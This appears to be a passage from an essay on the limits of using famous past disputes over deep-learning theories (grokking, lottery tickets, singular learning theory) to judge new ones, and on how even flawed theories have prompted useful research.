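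### The limits of arguing from famous disputes

The six older disputes are a poor sample for estimating how often new theories fail. They became famous because a bold claim met strong opposition. A claim that others tested and quietly accepted would not have produced a dispute, and neither would a wrong claim that everyone ignored. The starting odds of 1:4 in the example are therefore only illustrative. Someone who counted every published theory might get a higher or much lower figure.

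The five questions have a similar problem. They come from disputes whose outcomes are already known, so it is no surprise that they would have helped in those disputes. By the standards above, this is an explanation fitted after the fact. Applying the questions to singular learning theory is a fairer test, but we can't judge the result until that dispute is settled too.

Wrong or overstated theories have also led to good work. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit research on grokking with exposing a numerical flaw in softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and prompting a more stable version. They also say that ideas from lottery tickets influenced methods for storing weights with less precision and for fine-tuning only a few of them. Some of this work might have happened anyway, since engineers had other reasons to want smaller and cheaper models. Still, anyone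 who had demanded proof before studying these theories would have missed some of these benefits. Researchers should need little evidence to explore a theory and much more to rely on it.
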